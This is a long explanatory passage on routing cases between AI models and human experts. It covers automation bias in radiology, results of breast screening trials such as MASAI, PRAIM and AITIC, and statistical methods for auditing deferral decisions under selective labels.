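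|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's answer | about 56.5% |
| Both the message and the answer | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) The message raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, although it contained no information about the photograph's contents. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took it as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder. They suggest that future studies record response times, which could test this.

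Seeing the model's answer lowered accuracy because people and the model tended to err on the same photographs. Where the model was right, most participants already agreed with it, and seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Where it was wrong, participants were often unsure, and unsure participants followed the model more. Seeing the wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is below chance.

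With these figures, showing the answer therefore raises accuracy only if the model is right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of passed cases. In the test, the model was right on 50% of them, by design. Among all the photographs that this router would pass, it was right on 57.7%, so showing the answer would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points.

The participants were not experts, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact effects to hold for other data. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same test. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but their results otherwise differed from those of the participants. The effect on the whole system was only 0.035 points, because the 3.5-point effect applied to just 1% of the photographs. The same effect would matter much more in a hospital that passes a third of its scans to experts.

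The 58.4% accuracy on the passed photographs may be the most useful figure for a developer. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to tune the router, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time, so a developer who assumed the same accuracy on the passed photographs would have greatly overestimated it. The gap doesn't measure the effect of routing, because the two figures come from different people and different photographs.

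### When the expert sees the model's answer

Radiologists also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

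Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied the whole range of AI predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. About 180 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. This is a problem for routers based on uncertainty, because they pass experts the uncertain cases.

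Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors in how radiologists combined the evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 50% before the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70% after looking at the image. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply to (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the probability is still 70%.

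Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue for dividing cases between the AI and radiologists instead of sharing them. For each case, a hospital can use the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. The third option was rarely the best, given the errors that radiologists made, and it saves no time. They add that the conclusion would change if training or better software could correct the errors.

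Later work mostly supports dividing cases between AI and people but is less clear about hiding the AI's answer from them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment. Participants again gave the AI too little weight, and they also made less effort when it was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and passed the uncertain ones to people with the AI's prediction shown, but showing it had almost no benefit. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. All of this evidence concerns assistance, but it is relevant to routing because it shows what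 happens when a router passes a case with the model's answer attached.

Software can also withhold the AI's answer until the expert has formed her own opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" used in Germany. The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI. If she calls it unsuspicious but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software shows her the region and prompts her to reconsider. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study, GEMINI, in which none of the usual readers could see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible. The first opinions stay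 independent, but the extra review adds readings instead of saving them.

### A harder and sicker mix of cases

An expert is less accurate on harder cases, even if she works the same way. Learning to defer accounts for this by estimating her accuracy on similar cases, but her behaviour may also depend on how common the disease is among the cases she reads. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

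A risk score sorts scans into a group where cancer is common and a group where it is very rare. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 1.7 of the Transpara software gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 scans and a tenth of scans score 10, about one in 19 of the high-scoring scans has a cancer that screening would find, compared with one in 167 of all scans and about one in 1,160 of the lower-scoring scans. The mammogram experiment suggests that readers should miss fewer cancers in the high-scoring group and more in the low-scoring one.

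Part of this change in behaviour is reasonable. Suppose a faint mark is ten times as likely on a scan with cancer as on one without. If 0.6% of scans have cancer, a scan with the mark has about a 6% chance of cancer. In the high-scoring pile, where 5.2% do, the same mark means about a 35% chance. A radiologist who doesn't know which pile she is reading can't judge the mark correctly. This is a reason to tell her that the router passed the case, even if the software hides the model's own answer.

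### Less time for each case

When a router keeps the easy cases for the AI, the cases left for experts also take longer on average. In the German data, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read a scan that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds to read any other scan. About 59% of scans in the AI group were tagged as normal, so removing them would cut the number of scans by 59% but the reading time by only 46%.

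A quota based on the average reading time before routing will be too high for the scans that remain. At the old average of about 50 seconds, a radiologist could read 71 scans an hour. The scans left after routing take 67 seconds each, so she can read 54. If she still has to read 71, she must hurry, on scans that are more likely to show cancer. In a small pilot study, *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The share of scans with a major miss rose from 10% at normal speed to about 27% at the faster speed. Overloaded experts may also start to approve cases with hardly a look.

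### Loss of skill

Experts may get worse at a task that they do less often or do with constant help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out polyps during the procedure. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards.

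The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. It also tested AI assistance, not routing, because a doctor carried out every procedure and the AI only pointed things out.

Routing could affect skill differently. If AI handles 64% of a radiologist's scans, she reads about 3,600 of every 10,000 she would have read before. She sees nearly as many cancers but far fewer normal breasts, and radiologists learn to recognise cancer partly by seeing normal variation. But more practice on difficult scans might make her better at them. The breast screening studies below were not designed to measure either effect. These effects matter most when the AI system fails and experts have to take back the cases it used to handle. A hospital can limit the risk of losing skill by giving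 each radiologist some randomly chosen scans to read without AI, which would also show whether her accuracy is falling.

### Choosing what information to send with the case

In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing the clinical history helped radiologists, but seeing the AI's prediction did not. The policy of Giacchetta and colleagues, described earlier, chooses the cases on which to show such extra information, but the best choice can also depend on which expert receives it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system that chooses the expert and the information together.

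Suppose an error costs 100, and the system can send an analyst the customer's full payment history at a cost of 2.

| Analyst | Fee | Chance of error without history | Chance of error with history | Total cost without history | Total cost with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 10% | 9% | 18 | 19 |
| Ben | 5 | 15% | 4% | 20 | 11 |

An ordinary router compares the analysts without the history and chooses Ana. The best choice is to send the case to Ben with the history, which costs 7 less. In general, the system should find the lowest-cost option for each expert, including sending no extra information, and then choose the expert whose option costs least. It uses expected costs because it has to decide before it sees what the information contains.

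A developer might try to train this by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can go wrong even with unlimited data. In one example, expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without the information. But one version of the combined loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, and the lower score wins. Expert 2 is chosen, with 0.40 against 0.60, because expert 1's score includes the penalty for using the information, an option nobody would pick.

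Treating every pair of expert and information source as a separate option avoids this error but can waste data. Buying every source for every training case is expensive, so a developer might buy one for a random half of the cases and count those cases double. Suppose an option always costs 0.5 and the highest possible cost is 2. Each case with the source then saves 1.5 compared with the maximum, which counts as 3 after doubling. The standard method averages these savings over all cases and subtracts the result from the maximum. If the developer buys the source for five of ten cases, the estimated cost is 2 − 15/10 = 0.5, which is correct. If chance leads the developer to buy it for six, the estimate is 0.2, and for four it is 0.8, although the true cost is still 0.5.

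Montreuil and colleagues reduce this noise by using one expert's answer without extra information as a reference, because that answer is known for every training case. Suppose the reference expert is right 80% of the time. An option that errs on 10% of the cases she gets right and 60% of those she gets wrong has an overall error rate of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Every training case helps estimate the 80%, including those for which the developer bought no extra information. On two datasets, the version trained with all the sources had the lowest average loss at every price for information.

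The method assumes that a developer can find out how each expert would answer with and without each source. That is easy if the expert is software. A radiologist who has seen a patient's history can't then read the scan as if she hadn't, so a hospital would need different radiologists or a long gap between readings.

### Tests on past medical records

Much of the early clinical evidence for routing came from past records. The best-known example is Google's CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. CoDoC learns the range of AI scores where clinicians did better than the AI and passes those cases to them. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, missed the same share of cancers, and reduced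 clinicians' workload by 66%.

The clinicians in those records read the scans in routine practice, before any router existed. The calculation assumes they would have given the same answers if they had received only the passed scans. The experiments on messages, visible answers and rare cancers all give reasons to doubt this, though the result could be either too high or too low.

The same limit applies to a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 scans by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that sending only high-risk scans for a second reading could reduce reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

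Thresholds set on past records may also need changing in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS, the British health service, and then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled earlier studies and found an average AUC of about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital therefore can't assume that a router will be as accurate as it was elsewhere.

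### Breast screening in practice

Three large studies have tested AI in working European screening programmes, where two radiologists normally read every scan. They used it differently.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to standard reading or to a workflow with AI. In the AI workflow, a system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

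In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read every scan. The AI tagged more than half the scans as normal and applied the safety net to the most suspicious 1.5%. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software with AI.

In the AITIC study in Spain, the AI alone classified low-risk scans, those with a Transpara score of 1 to 7, as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Every scan also went through standard reading, so the two methods could be compared on the same women and no woman's result depended on the AI.

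| Measure (AI workflow v standard) | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 461,818 | 31,301 |
| Radiologists who read a low-risk scan | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 | 7.3 v 6.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 v 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 v 38.3 | 55 v 48 |
| Reduction in readings | 44% | none | 64% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 v 1.76 | needs further follow-up | impossible to compare |

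The MASAI detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the recall rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The PRAIM rates are adjusted for differences between the groups.

#### MASAI

Interval cancers appear between screenings, after a scan that was reported as clear. They are a good test of a workflow because they include cancers that the readers missed. In MASAI, the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI workflow passed because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20, the limit set in advance. But the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

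Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and the sensitivities imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Without AI, many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm.

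MASAI is the strongest evidence that a workflow containing a router can be safe, but it can't show how much the routing contributed. The 44% reduction in readings means that only about one scan in nine got a second reader. Removing second readers can't directly find extra cancers. The AI's marks may have helped radiologists find them, or radiologists may have looked harder at the small set of high-risk scans, which would be an effect of routing. Separating these explanations would require another trial group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks. MASAI does show that, within the trial's limit, any harm from using fewer readers was no greater than the benefit of the AI's support.

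A larger British trial will test a similar change, to find out whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years.

#### PRAIM

The results of PRAIM depend heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and a smaller lead in cancers found, 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0, than after it. Some radiologists had read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues weighted scans according to the pair of readers and the AI's prediction. Several checks, including one with a fake intervention, found no sign of remaining bias. The results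 are still more open to doubt than those of a randomized trial, because the correction turned a 16% higher recall rate into a slightly lower one.

Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, so it tested assistance. Most of the gain in cancer detection may have come from the safety net, which led to 204 diagnoses among 260,739 women, or 0.8 per 1,000, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Much of the gain was in cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some cancers confined to the ducts never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

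The study does contain some evidence about routing. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If the AI had cleared those scans without a radiologist, screening would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers it found, or 1.2%, and avoided the other 1,885 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. But nobody ran screening this way, and the calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed on scans tagged as normal.

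#### AITIC

AITIC comes closest to testing deferral, and its paired design makes it possible to separate the effect of routing from that of AI support. Standard reading found 198 cancers, 11 of them on scans that the AI cleared. Routing saved nearly two-thirds of the readings, but on its own it would have reduced the total to 187 cancers, a loss of 5.6%. On the scans that the AI passed to them, radiologists with AI support found 228 cancers, 41 more than standard reading found on the same scans. The whole increase in detection therefore came from the support.

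The 41 extra cancers are also evidence against a general rule that experts should never see the AI's answer, since these radiologists did better with it on the scans that a router had passed to them. One possible reason is that in screening the AI often marks something small that the radiologist hasn't noticed, whereas in the chest X-ray experiment it gave radiologists a probability to weigh against their own. The radiologists with AI support also recalled more women, so some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to recall.

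Chow's rule can be used to judge whether the saving justifies the loss. The AI cleared 19,917 scans, which saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers lost. At the German average of 39 seconds for a scan tagged as normal, that is about 39 hours of reading per cancer. A programme short of radiologists may be able to prevent more harm by using those hours elsewhere. The type of scan also matters. Nine of the 11 cancers were on tomosynthesis scans, and only two were lost among the 17,333 women who had ordinary mammograms.

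Recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's 5% limit for non-inferiority. OncoDaily correctly reports that the recall rate failed this standard, while Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* says that it passed. About 220 more women were recalled, and 30 more cancers were found. The extra recalls require appointments and often further scans, which offset part of the work saved in reading. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care recommends working out how many more clinicians a tool will require before it is introduced.

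AITIC can't measure interval cancers because every woman also had standard reading. If a radiologist saw a tumour on a scan the AI had cleared, the woman was treated. Finding out how many cancers appear later would require a trial in which women depend on the AI's clearance, which would be harder to justify ethically.

#### Randomising the flagged cases

The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial tested the routing decision more directly, although it sent women to an extra test rather than to an expert. An AI model examined mammograms that radiologists had reported as clear and flagged women who might have a hidden cancer. The researchers then offered MRI scans to a random group of the flagged women. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that late detection was less than a fifth as common among those who had the scan.

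UA.News' *Sweden* reports that the AI flagged 4,555 of 59,810 women, of whom 1,315 took part in the randomised comparison. Over 27 months, doctors detected cancer late in 5 per 1,000 of the women offered MRI and 26 per 1,000 of those not offered it. A cancer counted as late if it appeared between screenings, was an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes. Among women the AI rated low-risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000 without any MRI.

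These figures show that the AI chose the right women for MRI. MRI prevented about 21 late detections per 1,000 flagged women, while even a perfect test could have prevented fewer than 3 per 1,000 among the women who were not flagged. The rates are based on few cases, perhaps 17 women against 3 if the two groups were equal in size, and the trial has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

A screening programme could test its human readers in the same way. It would randomly choose some high-scoring and some low-scoring scans and give half of each group a second reader. If the second reader finds many more cancers among the high-scoring scans, the score is a good guide to which scans should get a second reader.

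## Testing whether the cases were routed correctly

To check a routing decision, an auditor needs the model's answer, the expert's answer and the correct answer. She rarely has all three, because no expert answered the cases the model kept, and for many cases nobody ever learns the correct answer.

### What the records leave out

These gaps would matter less if they were random, but with selective labels they depend on earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail and loans as examples. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. A bank likewise never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

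Missing outcomes for declined purchases can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model decides 1,000 purchases itself, approving 900 and declining 100. Fraud turns up in 9 of the approved purchases, so the recorded accuracy is 99%. If 40 of the declined purchases were honest, the true accuracy is 95.1%. Collecting more of these records wouldn't reveal the difference, because they cover only approved purchases.

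Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies predicting acute heart disease from ECGs. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect have the disease, so a tool's accuracy among tested patients can differ from its accuracy among all patients.

An auditor might estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes she knows. This fails if the person who decided had information that the records lack, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. For example, an analyst may phone customers and approve only the purchases of those who reassure her. An approved purchase and a declined one can then look identical in the records but differ in risk. Without further assumptions, the auditor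 may be able to estimate only a range for the error rate.

An auditor can use differences in analysts' leniency to compare a model with an analyst. Suppose a shop assigns purchases to analysts at random, and a lenient analyst approves 95% while a strict one approves 80%. To test a model that would approve 80%, the auditor takes the purchases the lenient analyst approved and has the model decline the riskiest until 80% of her original caseload remains. The shop knows the outcome of every remaining purchase, so the auditor can compare their fraud rate with that of the purchases the strict analyst approved.

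An auditor can't always find out what the correct answer to a case was. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery for patients whose treatment can prevent anyone from observing the outcome. It uses ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is certain and otherwise relies on experts' judgements of what would have happened. An auditor who does the same should report the two results separately, because agreement with an expert's judgement is weaker evidence than agreement with a known outcome.

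### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample provides the missing expert answers and correct answers for the cases in it. The operator draws the sample at random from the cases the AI kept, has an expert answer them, and establishes the correct answers from the best source available, such as a follow-up test or a panel of specialists.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random kept cases and finds no errors. If the model were wrong on 1% of kept cases, the chance of 300 right answers would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. She can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If she finds no errors in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so she needs about 3,000 checks with no errors to show that the rate is below 0.1%. One error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

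If the sample is a small part of the kept cases, the limit hardly depends on how many cases were kept. But the same error rate means more wrong decisions when more cases are kept. With 40,000 kept cases, an error rate just under 1% means almost 400 wrong decisions.

The person auditing a model should judge each case without seeing the model's answers. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited an automated system that had classified 19,405 research papers from two databases. A reviewer checked 1,000 of the papers, sampled in proportion to each database's share of the total, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. The reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons. To correct for the errors found, the paper multiplies one of the AI's main counts by 0.415, cutting it by more than half.

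A single checker's mistakes can outnumber the model's. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases and the checker on 5%, independently. They will disagree on 5.9% of cases, and the model will be right in most of those. The auditor should therefore have someone else settle the disagreements before counting them as model errors.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A simple random sample contains few cases of any rare kind. If the imperfect router from the 1,000-case example handled 50,000 cases a month, it would keep 37,500 routine cases and 2,500 unusual ones for the model. The model would get 5% of the routine cases and 40% of the unusual ones wrong. A random sample of 600 kept cases would include about 38 unusual ones, too few to estimate their error rate to within 15 percentage points.

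If the auditor draws 300 cases of each kind, that margin falls to about 5.5 points. She can expect to find 15 errors among the routine cases and 120 among the unusual ones. This gives a raw error rate of 135/600 = 22.5%, which is far too high for all kept cases because she oversampled the kind on which the model makes more errors. To correct this, she weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each sampled routine case represents 37,500/300 = 125 kept cases, and each unusual one represents 2,500/300 = 8.3. The estimated total is 15 × 125 + 120 × 8.3, or about 2,875 errors, which is 7.2% of the 40,000 kept cases.

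Oversampling slightly widens the margin of error on the overall rate, to 2.3 points from the 2.1 that a simple random sample of 600 would give. An auditor who cares only about the overall rate should instead use Neyman allocation, which gives each kind of case a share of the sample proportional to the number of such cases times the standard deviation of their errors. Here, unusual cases would get 78 of the 600 places.

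The auditor can also use a model that predicts how likely each case is to be wrong. If its predictions average 5% over all kept cases, and the actual error rate in the weighted audit sample is 2.2 points higher than predicted, the corrected estimate is 7.2%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an estimate of this form is unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the auditor sets each case's chance of selection in advance and the prediction for a case doesn't use that case's own result. The margin of error shrinks when the predictions are good and can grow when they are bad.

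### Why complaints and doubtful cases mislead

Many organisations check only the cases that someone complains about. Complaints are worth investigating, but they come only from people who notice an error and object. In a shop that uses a model to screen purchases for fraud, only some of the honest customers it wrongly declines will complain, and a fraudster whose purchase it approves won't. The number of complaints can also double because the shop adds a complaint button, even if the model makes no more errors.

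Checking only the kept cases with the lowest confidence can overstate the error rate and miss most of the errors. Suppose the model keeps 10,000 cases and is wrong on 20% of the 1,000 least confident and 3% of the other 9,000. An auditor who checks only those 1,000 finds a 20% error rate, when the rate for all kept cases is 4.7%. She also misses 270 of the 470 errors, including the confident mistakes that the router is least able to catch.

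An audit that checks only flagged records can't find the ones a system missed, and those misses can cause most of the bias in later analysis. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited both flagged and unflagged records that a language model had labelled. In a pilot with 350 LinkedIn records, the audit found 62 misses and 8 false positives. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the analysis that used the labels, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, so the next checks needed to go to unflagged records. Adding a rule based on location reduced the misses' share to 51%, and it then made sense to divide the checks between flagged and unflagged records.

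### The effect on passed cases

Passed cases are easier to audit if the operator stores the model's answer to each one and the correct answer becomes known. In the 1,000-case example, the imperfect router passed 200 cases, which raised accuracy on those cases by 17.5 points and overall accuracy by 3.5 points.

The auditor should also calculate the effect for each kind of case, because the overall effect is positive even though some cases were routed wrongly. The effect is +25 points on the 150 unusual cases and −5 points on the 50 routine ones, which the router should have kept.

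If the expert and the model err independently within each kind of case, a sample of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect that runs from about 10 to 25 points, or 2 to 5 points of overall accuracy.

An operator who won't release the model's individual answers can still report summary figures. Palomba and colleagues show that dividing the gain in overall accuracy by the share of cases passed to human experts gives the same effect, but the auditor then has to trust the operator's figure for the model's accuracy.

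Palomba and colleagues calculated the effect for seven routing methods on five datasets. The table shows the method they selected as most accurate on each dataset, with the model keeping about 80% of cases.

| Data | Expert alone | Model alone | Whole system | Effect on passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 77.2% | 68.9% | 77.1% | 39.6 points |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 95.8% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 20.0 points |
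| Photographs of galaxies | 74.3% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 6.8 points (not significant) |
| Tweets, some with hate speech | 90.8% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 23.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.2% | 87.0% | 20.9 points |

Deferral brought no significant gain on the galaxies. The "expert" was one annotator picked at random from 30, and the majority vote of the 30 counted as the correct label. The model matched that majority more often than a single annotator did. When the router deferred more than about a third of the galaxies to the annotator, the estimated effect of deferral was negative.

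The evidence is less clear than Palomba and colleagues suggest when they conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation for this task. The 6.8-point effect had a p-value of 0.047, which would pass the usual 0.05 standard, but they required a p-value below 0.000075 because they ran 665 tests. This prevents false discoveries but makes real effects easy to miss. An auditor who tests one router at one threshold, both chosen beforehand, doesn't need such a strict standard.

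A large effect can come from a poor model, so it doesn't prove the system is good. One of the seven methods produced an X-ray model that was right only 51.2% of the time. At the same 80% setting, the effect on passed cases was 88.7 points, yet the whole system was right on only 63.2% of the images, while the expert alone would have been right on 87.1%. An auditor should report the effect together with the accuracy of the whole system and of the expert alone.

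### Differences between groups

At 80% coverage, the effect of the selected X-ray router on passed cases was 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the effect for men was significant, and the same was true at most other coverage levels. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male but not female patients.

That conclusion is too strong, because a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another don't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the reported p-values gives a difference of 11.7 points between men and women, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 26. With another of the seven routers, the effect was slightly larger for women (18.8 points) than for men (17.5), but again only the result for men met the strict standard. It would be sensible to collect more data on women before dismissing the difference or acting on it.

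A smaller effect for one group can also have a harmless cause. If the model is already more accurate on women's X-rays, an expert has fewer errors to correct. The auditor therefore needs each group's final error rate as well as the effect.

Selective labels can distort these comparisons too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure group differences only among people whose outcomes are known. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants in one group and 20% in another. If approved applicants in both groups repay equally often, the recorded outcomes will show no difference.

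### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If the operator never stored the model's answers on passed cases, the auditor can use regression discontinuity, which compares cases that just missed the threshold with cases that just crossed it. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2022) traces the method to a 1960 study and describes it as one of the most credible ways to measure an effect without an experiment.

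Suppose the router gives each purchase a score from 0 to 1 and passes those scoring 0.60 or more to an expert. The auditor plots the accuracy of the final decisions against the score and fits a line on each side of 0.60. If the line for kept cases reaches 82% at the threshold and the line for passed cases starts at 90%, the expert raises accuracy by 8 percentage points at the threshold.

The method assumes continuity, meaning that if either the model or the expert decided the cases on both sides of 0.60, that party's average accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold. Purchases scoring 0.599 and 0.601 are then comparable, so the jump must come from the change of decision-maker.

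Cattaneo and Titiunik consider deliberate control of the score the most important threat. If a fraudster learns how to get a score of 0.59, the purchases just below the threshold will include more fraud than those just above it. The jump at the threshold will then partly reflect this difference in the purchases, as well as the change in who decides.

The assumption can't be proved, but three checks can expose a failure:

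- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold.
- Features fixed before routing, such as the customer's age, should not jump there either.
- The auditor should usually find no jump at false thresholds, such as 0.50 or 0.70.

The result applies only to cases near the threshold. An expert who adds 8 points at 0.60 might add 40 at 0.95. The method also can't detect a confident mistake on a case that scored 0.05. Palomba and colleagues point out that if an operator used several thresholds, such as 0.50 for some moderators and 0.70 for others, an auditor with data from each can estimate the effect between them under extra assumptions.

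The local result is still useful for setting the threshold. If reviews are free, the router should pass more cases to experts when the jump is positive and fewer when it is negative. On the synthetic data, the jump was −35.6 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +48.5 points when it kept 60%, with no clear effect at 40% or 50%. The system was most accurate at 40%.

On the real data, most of the jumps were not significant. The test sets were small, with about 880 images for the X-rays, and the estimates depend mostly on cases near the threshold. One exception was the tweets at 90% coverage, where the expert added 34.8 points at the threshold. Some jumps on the galaxy data were significantly negative, but that data failed the checks. Most of its scores were close to one value, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in the kind of image. An auditor who has a choice should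 therefore ask for the stored answers, which give a more precise result and cover all the cases passed to the expert.

### Evaluating an assignment rule that nobody used

An operator may also want to know whether a different rule for choosing experts would have worked better. If the current rule always sends a given kind of case to Ana, the operator can't tell from the records how Ben would have done. Choosing between them at random with known probabilities lets the operator estimate this.

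Suppose the current rule gives each of 1,000 similar cases to Ana with a probability of 80% and to Ben with 20%. Ana gets 720 of her 800 right and Ben gets 190 of his 200 right, for an accuracy of 91%. A proposed rule would reverse the probabilities. To estimate its accuracy, the auditor weights each result by

probability under the proposed rule / probability under the current rule.

Ana's results get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and Ben's get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is (720 × 0.25 + 190 × 4)/1,000 = 94%. It is less precise than the figure for the current rule, because most of it comes from Ben's 200 cases, each counted four times.

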